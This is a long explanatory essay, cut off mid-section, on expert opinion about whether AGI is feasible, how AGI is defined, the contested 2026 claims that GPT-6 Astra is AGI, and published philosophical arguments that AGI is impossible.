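# Do serious researchers doubt AGI? Expert opinion on its feasibility and how it has been reported

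## The claim and the separate questions it runs together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Researchers disagree about how broad and capable a machine would have to be to count as AGI, and about what test it would have to pass.

People who argue about AGI often appeal to experts, some saying that no serious researcher doubts it and others that none believes in it. Both claims circulate in many wordings, and neither has a known first author. They are consensus claims, which attribute a view to all or nearly all of the experts in some group.

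The journalist Tristan Greene made the claim in the technology outlet The Stack in 2025. He wrote that technology insiders "appear to have formed a majority opinion" and that it is "no longer a question of if" human-level AI will emerge but when. He relied partly on median forecasts from the firm AIMultiple. The claim also appears in research papers. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) says AGI can "almost certainly" be built and reports "a clear consensus" that it will very likely arrive by the end of the century. Its evidence is a table of several opinions that, by the paper's own account, "diverge wildly" on the date. When The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts in April 2023 whether AI would ever reach AGI, it reported that "five out of five said yes".

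The opposite claim, that serious researchers don't believe in AGI, tends to be worded more narrowly. In *GPT-5*, a post of August 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that "nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe" in "pure scaling", or making the same kind of model ever larger, as a way to AGI. In the same post he asks for a chance for a different design, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world, and which he thinks would offer "a genuine shot at AGI". eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* dropped the qualification about scaling. Its headline stated that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI "unrealistic", but the figure comes from a survey question about scaling up current approaches.

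### Five questions

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-term technological prediction, describes experts as "deeply divided" over two overlapping issues: what AGI would do to society, and whether the world is heading towards a transformative AGI at all. The second issue gets less attention. It contains several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

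- Is AGI possible in principle?
- Can people build it in practice?
- Will current methods suffice?
- Will it come soon?
- Does it exist already?

Whether AGI is possible in principle is a question about physics, logic and the nature of mind. Someone who answers yes is committed only to the view that nothing rules such a machine out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of today's chatbots, went much further in The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*, saying "There's no question that at some point it's going to happen". Columbia Engineering reports that he called the term AGI misleading, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised, but thinks human-level machine intelligence is possible.

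The answer to the practical question depends on cost, skill and time. Someone can hold that the brain is a physical system, so a machine with its abilities would break no law of nature, and still believe that building one takes more computation or understanding than people will ever have. That person agrees that AGI is possible in principle but doubts that it is possible in practice.

LeCun is among those who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. OODA Loop quotes him calling a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. Doubting current methods does not commit a person to a particular date for AGI. A New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* reported many scientists as saying that AGI requires a new idea,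 and added that the idea "could arrive tomorrow", though the industry would then need years to develop it. A person can also doubt that "pure scaling" will lead to AGI without doubting "current methods", which is a broader term because present-day language models already use other computational modules to cover their weak spots.

"Soon" has no agreed length. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI at 2028 or 2029 in an interview reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, but listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as problems still to solve. LeCun told The Next Web (2024) that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence but that "it's gonna take a while". LessWrong's *AGI skepticism* quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that "it might happen someday", though he doubts that it will happen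 in the next couple of centuries. A date that was once distant can also become "soon" as the years pass. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recalls that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which was then 17 years away.

Whether AGI already exists became a matter of active debate in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there"; neither gave a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived years earlier, with the first models that had a general command of language. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel told Musser that today's machines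 do not yet qualify, though both are pioneers of the AGI field and are not considered doubters of its aim. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise objects that such announcements confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. His objection is to present systems and leaves open what later ones could do.

A "no" can therefore express three different doubts about AGI. Doubt about possibility is the belief that AGI cannot be built, either in principle or by any practical means. Doubt about method is the belief that current techniques will not produce it. Doubt about timing is the belief that it is possible but not close. Some people hold one of these doubts without the others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a firm statement of doubt about timing. It gives less than a 1% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all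 human work at human cost or less. But it also says "We agree AGI is possible", calls AGI likely, and mentions that its writers are investing their careers in AI.

### An invented researcher

A hypothetical researcher might see a 95% chance that AGI is possible in principle, a 60% chance that someone will build it by 2100, a 15% chance that current methods are sufficient, and a 5% chance that someone will build it by 2030. A reporter could describe her as a believer in AGI or a skeptic, depending on which estimate they quoted.

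| Consensus claim | Her relevant figure | How she counts |
|---|---|---|
| No serious researcher doubts that AGI is possible | 95% | Believer |
| It is a question of when, not if | 60% by 2100 | Believer if "more likely than not" is enough, doubter if the phrase means near certainty |
| Experts agree that AGI will very likely arrive this century | 60% by 2100 | Doubter |
| Experts think current methods will not get there | 15% | Doubter |
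| No serious researcher expects AGI soon | 5% by 2030 | Doubter |
| AGI has already arrived | At most 5% | Doubter |

Her figures are consistent. Anything built by 2030 will also have been built by 2100, and anything that gets built must be possible, so the probabilities cannot rise from "possible" to "by 2100" to "by 2030". Her 40% against arrival this century consists of 5 points for AGI being impossible in principle and 35 points for it being possible but not built in time. So only one-eighth of her doubt about this century is doubt that AGI is possible in principle. The other 35 points cover several futures, including those where the engineering proves too hard for anyone, AGI arrives in 2150, or societies decide against it. A forecast for 2100 is therefore only a rough guide to whether people can build AGI in practice.

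Her 15% for current methods is also consistent with her 60% for AGI by 2100. Even if AGI arrived by 2100 in every case where current methods suffice, those cases would account for only 15 of the 60 points. The other 45 depend on techniques that do not exist yet. A journalist could accurately report either that she expects AGI this century or that she thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach.

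### One doubter, or very few

"No serious researcher doubts AGI" is a claim about every serious researcher, so one qualified doubter makes it false, however many colleagues disagree with her. The opposite claim, that no serious researcher expects AGI, is false because Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize and runs one of the largest AI laboratories, forecasts it. A speaker can defend either claim by denying that the counterexample is "serious", but the argument is then about what that word means.

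Most people who talk this way probably mean something weaker, that very few researchers doubt AGI. Because this is a claim about a proportion, nobody can refute it by naming one doubter or establish it by naming a few believers. Testing it requires defining a group of researchers, sampling it without favouring one side, and asking everyone in the sample the same question.

Five experts answering yes is weak evidence about the whole field. Editors do not choose interviewees at random, but suppose The Conversation's five experts had been a random sample of AI researchers. If a share *p* of all researchers would have answered no, the chance of five yeses is (1 − *p*)^5, which is still about 5% when *p* is 45%. By the usual 95% standard, five yeses out of five are therefore compatible with more than two-fifths of the field saying no. Lowering that upper limit below 1% would take 299 random respondents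 with no one answering no, and even then the finding would be that fewer than one in a hundred researchers would say no, not that none would.

Claims about what experts think often don't identify any particular group. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, "experts say" that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, but the headline doesn't indicate which experts or how many. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is more open about whose views he is describing. He speaks of a "San Francisco Consensus" that AI systems will start to improve themselves and reach superintelligence within two to three years. "Everyone in San Francisco believes this", he said in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), and then corrected himself: "everyone I know, anyway". Music Business Worldwide's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* reports a different version, in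 which the name comes from the fact that "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco". That could be true even if most people in San Francisco thought the idea absurd. Schmidt has also said that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true", as quoted by Sadki in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The verb "doubt" is also ambiguous. In the weak sense, anyone who is less than certain doubts, including the invented researcher with her 95%, so "no serious researcher doubts" is almost automatically false. In the strong sense, to doubt something is to think it false, which goes well beyond being uncertain. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) found that most people in one camp of sceptics give superintelligence, a more demanding idea than AGI, a very small but usually nonzero probability. A reporter who writes that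 they believe it impossible misstates their view.

A researcher's silence about AGI is harder to interpret than stated uncertainty. Most AI research does not address AGI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposting of an older expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, describes general AI as having become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for a field focused on specific scientific and engineering problems. Someone who has worked on machine translation for twenty years and never written about AGI may think it inevitable, impossible, or not worth considering. Neither that silence nor an unanswered questionnaire is evidence for either side. Others reject the question, so a yes-or-no tally cannot record their view. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the question whether scaling will lead to AGI "probably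 ill-conceived", because he finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Written arguments are the best evidence against a universal claim because readers can check the authors' qualifications and see exactly what they deny. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* cites five works from 2019 to 2025, among them one by Landgrebe and Smith and one by Fjelland, for the view that current AI methods are structurally incapable of general intelligence. Five works cannot show how common the view is. They may even make it seem more common than it is, since researchers who take the possibility of AGI for granted have little reason to write papers defending it.

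Small polls of conference attendees or hand-picked eminent people can show that some of those polled hold a view, and sometimes how opinion divides among them. They provide little evidence about anyone outside the group. If the answers are anonymous, even a flat "never" is a weak counterexample, because nobody can check whether the respondent was qualified.

A claim about what proportion of researchers hold a view needs a survey with a defined list of people, called the sampling frame. Even then, the claim holds only for that list, for those who replied, and for the question they answered. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The invented researcher would have agreed, and judging by his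 public record, so would LeCun, who expects human-level machines. The figure is good evidence that doubt about the method was widespread in early 2025, but it doesn't measure how many researchers think AGI is impossible. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a questionnaire asks only for a year and offers no way to answer "never", the absence of deniers from its results is not evidence that there are none.

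Public statements are solid evidence of what one person said on one date. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or possibly sooner by May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 that autumn, so a quotation less than a year old can misstate his view. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, suggested to Fortune that company forecasts have a financial motive, because businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Critics have something at stake too. In August 2025, Marcus presented a study from Arizona State University as full vindication of what he had argued for nearly 30 years. None of this makes the statements insincere, but most quotations come from people with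 strong views and an audience, so even a large number of them is a poor guide to what researchers who weren't interviewed think.

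## What "AGI" means in definitions, surveys and announcements

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on how nanotechnology and other emerging technologies might affect international security. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the phrase among computer scientists in the early 2000s. According to Voss, quoted by Fortune (2025), they meant a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can".

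The name "AGI" set Goertzel and his fellow pioneers apart from a field that had lowered its ambitions. Goertzel told Musser that during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in the field, people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". The pioneers expected machines to surpass the human level of intelligence one day and saw nothing special about that level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

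Later users of the term often set a higher standard than Voss, who asked only that a machine match a competent person. Some researchers now require it to equal any human expert at every task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but still narrow. He counts the first large language models as AGI because they were general, even though they were barely articulate. He argues that predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a machine that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks.

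### Four definitions and the tests they imply

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. Applying the definition strictly would require listing the work people are paid for, weighing each kind by its value, and comparing the machine with the people who do it, but the definition includes no such list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. OpenAI also has a looser definition, systems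 that are "generally smarter than humans", which The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) mistakenly attributed to the charter.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid of breadth and performance. The performance levels are "emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". They rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI". Under their scheme, whether AGI exists depends on which level is meant. The implied test compares a system with skilled adults on a broad set of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They described what such a test should be like but did not supply one.

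*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a score that measures AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts existing psychological tests for machines. The domains are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of intelligence testing. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. Each domain contributes a tenth of the total, so a machine that cannot store new memories could still score 90%, and readers need the ten separate scores as well as the total.

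According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a contract to define AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. This is the least psychological of the definitions, and financial accounts could show whether a system had met it, at least once the profits had been made. But a system could meet it by doing one very profitable thing well, and a machine with every human ability would fail if competitors drove its price down to cost.

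| Definition | Breadth of tasks | Human level to match | Physical work | Capability or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans", with no group specified | Not excluded | Capability, though work is the natural place to measure it |
| Morris and colleagues | Wide range of tasks, including learning new skills | Five levels, from unskilled to better than everyone | Excluded | Capability |
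| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | Excluded | Capability |
| Reported Microsoft and OpenAI threshold | None specified | None | Irrelevant | Capability in wording, but sales would be the evidence |

The criteria in the physical work column can by themselves change whether a machine counts as AGI. A machine confined to a computer could score 100% on the Hendrycks scale and be unable to change a bandage or rewire a house. Whether it would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the value of paid work comes from manual labor, and on whether work that people do under a machine's direction counts as the machine's.

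Definitions also differ in how much deployment they require. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in widely adopted products and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That delay is a weak guide to how long AI will take, because software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

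Surveys also differ in what they ask about. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour (FAOL), although a headline could call either one "AGI". The meaning of HLMI has also changed, from machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person in Müller and Bostrom's survey to machines that outperform people at every task in later surveys. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need criteria that someone can check, which tends to narrow the target. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of expert surveys.

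### What Huang and Brockman meant

Jensen Huang said twice in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, but he explained what he meant only the first time. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang said in March that "AGI has already been achieved", at a time when recent research papers concluded that it had not been. According to R&D World, Huang was speaking to the podcaster Lex Fridman and counted as AGI an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. This standard requires one commercial hit, not the sustained competence needed to run a company, so someone who thinks AGI means the ability to do Huang's own job could agree with him about what AI agents can do and still conclude that AGI does not exist.

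Huang made his second declaration, "AGI has arrived", in a post on X on 6 September about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained the model. The Next Web points out that Nvidia sold the chips, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and expects to sell OpenAI many more chips. This financial interest is a reason to want a definition from Huang, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

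Greg Brockman's position is harder to state because he has described AGI in several ways. In autumn 2025 he called it a "continuous process", according to Fortune (2025). R&D World reported that in spring 2026 he told an interviewer he was "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though it would still be "jagged", superhuman at some things and poor at others. This description leaves out physical work and emphasises the machine's weakest performances over its best.

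At the Astra launch on 3 September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he connected the "AGI era" with the model's ability to operate a computer as a person would, and that he thought AGI had come in pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the announcement, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is partly a prediction about how people will use the word.

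OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring it, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, as quoted by Siegler. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the company also launched Astra without a result on one of its own benchmarks of economic work. That result would have been especially relevant because OpenAI's charter makes economic work the criterion for AGI.

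### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, took up the question a week after the launch. Neither man had offered a test, so the society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, starting from the position that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and needs no body; the coffee test, which requires a body because the machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and the employment test, in which it has to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

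AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. It also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it.

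Business Standard collected strong but incomplete results for Astra on office work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't measure the share of the economy's work that Astra can do, and without human workers' scores on the same tasks, they don't show whether it outperforms people.

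The comparison also includes ten varied tasks that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consulting firm, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus also helped develop the Hendrycks definition, whose standard is a well-educated adult, so Forrester's complaint is that he switched to a harder test once the argument was about a particular model. He could answer that the definition is meant to score a system's progress, while the tasks were written for a bet and had to leave little room for dispute.

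Much of the argument about Astra concerned one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. It puts an AI system into small game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, each from a different harness, the software that presents the game to the model and sends its moves back.

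The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, so they slightly understate the harness's effect. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% under Standard and 99.9% under Provider Adapter. At "low", it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

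Both scores are valid, but the harnesses measure different things. Standard allows a fair comparison between companies, while Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory tools its developer built for it. People remember what they have just tried when they play the games, which is an argument for using Provider Adapter. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under Standard conditions. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% under Provider Adapter with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under Standard. Astra scored 62.7% under Standard, which is still a very large improvement.

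ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the benchmark's levels, which is one measure of efficiency. The median for each level came from those who completed it, among about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had tested. Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it considers the games too closed and predictable to represent the real world.

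Counting actions within a game also leaves out the training the player needed. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from much less reading. Astra could beat the human baseline on every level without meeting that standard.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applies a different standard. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra cannot. A single such failure would show that Astra had not matched them all, whatever its average score.

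### How one researcher can give three answers

A researcher can give different answers about AGI without changing her mind about any machine. Suppose she believes that language models can already attempt an open-ended range of tasks, that no existing system learns on the job over months as a new employee does, and that robots able to do every manual job are forty years away. If a reporter uses "AGI" as Agüera y Arcas does, she will say it already exists. If the reporter means a machine that could take over every occupation, she will say it is decades away. If asked whether her field should aim for AGI, she might say the goal is incoherent because the word covers both of these machines and several others.

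Marcus comes close to being a real example. He denies that present systems are AGI, and he has argued that a hybrid design would have a genuine chance of reaching it. But in an October 2025 keynote reported by R&D World, he said that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". He prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. A journalist could accurately quote him as someone who denies that AGI is here, believes that it can be built, or rejects the whole project.

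Differing definitions of AGI weaken both consensus claims from the previous section. A speaker can make "no serious researcher doubts AGI" more plausible by choosing an easy definition, and "no serious researcher expects it soon" more plausible by choosing a hard one. A survey that asks whether AGI already exists, without defining it, measures both what respondents mean by the term and what they think of current systems. The definition also affects policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought was left.

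### Whether AGI is too vague to be a research goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the field should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal because the contested term makes it harder to choose good goals. They do not argue that AGI is impossible. They describe six traps that the term aggravates. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Another, which they call "generality debt", is putting off decisions about what a system is for and how to check that it works, on the grounds that it will be general. They also object to treating the choice of goal as purely technical when it depends on values. They want the field to pursue multiple, more specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

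The events of September 2026 are a good example of the first complaint. Huang, Brockman and the AGI Society were all discussing whether one model was AGI, but they had no shared account of what would settle it. OpenAI's charter is an example of the point about values. It defines AGI by "economically valuable work", meaning work people pay for, so it counts care in a nursing home but not the same care given to one's own parents.

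A common reply to such arguments is that vague concepts can still have clear cases. Nobody can name the number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI. A machine that did every intellectual and manual job as well as the best human workers, learned new ones as quickly as they do, and needed no supervision would satisfy all the technical definitions above. Researchers don't have to decide whether to call Astra AGI before asking whether anyone could build that machine. The term's vagueness therefore matters little when researchers are asked whether AGI is possible, as long as the question specifies the clear case.

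The reply works less well for dates, because a forecaster has to say which point in the blurred region she means, and that region may span decades. It also leaves much of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument unanswered. A goal is useful when people can tell whether they are getting closer to it, but a system can advance quickly on one definition of AGI while barely moving on another. Astra made a large advance on ARC-AGI-3, for example, but that did not bring it closer to passing the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

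Precise tests have a drawback too, because people may stop believing in them once a machine passes. Turing proposed his imitation game because he thought "intelligent" was too ill-defined to argue about. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praised him for avoiding the question this way, and the interviewer remarked that machines had passed that point long ago. They then discussed what AGI is.

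Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement over AGI to differing definitions, but they find that a substantial part remains when people share both a definition and the evidence. Researchers with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

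## Published arguments that AGI is impossible or intractable

Some academics have published books and papers arguing that nobody will ever build AGI, which is direct evidence against the claim that no serious researcher doubts its feasibility. Some of them think that no computer could match a human mind. Others accept that a suitable program exists in principle but argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time. John Searle is often listed among these doubters, but he held neither view.

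### Older arguments about skill, proof and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his criticism in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI programs at the time applied explicit rules to symbols, and Dreyfus denied that such programs could reach human intelligence. His main premise was that human skill is largely tacit. An experienced driver brakes at the right moment without consulting a rule, and any rule written to describe this has exceptions that need rules of their own. Dreyfus also thought that people notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a human upbringing.

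The best reply to the point about tacit skill is that modern neural networks don't need anyone to write down rules. A network learns to recognise faces from examples and stores what it has learned as millions of numbers that nobody can translate into rules. This doesn't address what Dreyfus said about bodies and needs. But he never claimed that every kind of artificial intelligence was impossible, and he allowed that someone might in principle build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human body. He criticised a method of building AI, as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus do today.

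In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no computer could match the human mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that cannot be proved using those rules. A computer that produces mathematical truths follows some such set of rules. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be that computer, and that the same reasoning applies to every other computer.

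The usual reply is that the mathematician hasn't outdone the machine. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and a computer following *F* can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody is in a position to know that about a set of rules complicated enough to reproduce everything a human mathematician would assert, and real mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine might do every job in the economy without recognising that its own Gödel statement is true. Penrose also attributed mathematical insight to physical processes that computers cannot simulate, which would still allow for an intelligent device that uses those processes and isn't a computer.

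Searle, also a philosopher, published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the characters people pass in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. A common reply is that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

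In his thought experiment, Searle assumed that the room gives perfect answers. He therefore granted the intelligent behaviour that most definitions of AGI require, but denied that it would show understanding. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, reports that some people take the same position on today's chatbots, believing that they pass Turing's test but agreeing with Searle that they are not intelligent.

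It is a mistake to list Searle as someone who doubts AGI. Saba (2022), a review of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, groups him with Penrose among the sceptics of "strong" AI, which Saba treats as an older name for AGI. But Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, whereas AGI is usually defined by what a machine can do. *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport's defence of the "yes" answer, classes Dreyfus's and Searle's objections as biological arguments against AI's success. That is fair to Searle only if success requires real understanding. He didn't object to the idea of a thinking machine, since he considered human bodies and brains to be machines.

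### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". This is a much broader claim than Dreyfus made, although Philosophy News calls their book a spiritual descendant of his. Jobst Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, Cognotekt. Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who uses philosophical theories about kinds of things to organise scientific data. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summed up their answer to Elon Musk's prediction of superhuman AI within five years as "not by 2025, not ever!" The second edition keeps the same core argument, according to the abstract on PhilPeople.

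Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning with page references. In slightly shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which are a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer comparable intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
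4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

- The system's parts, and the kinds of parts it has, change over time.
- Different parts interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act at once.
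- Averaging over the system's possible states doesn't predict its path.
- A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- Tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

The weather is an example of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which have none of these features and whose behavior engineers can predict with known mathematics. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system as long as it stays under control.

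Landgrebe and Smith make a second argument, which Simon calls the argument from coping. Markets, weather and other people are complex systems too, and an AGI would have to cope with them at least as well as people do. Landgrebe and Smith hold that AI programs are only models fitted to data and that no such model can stay accurate in a world whose patterns keep changing, so no AI program will cope as well as people do.

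### Rapaport's reply and the authors' answer

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, grants that the brain is a complex system but disputes the premises that AGI requires emulating the brain and that complex systems are mathematically impossible to model.

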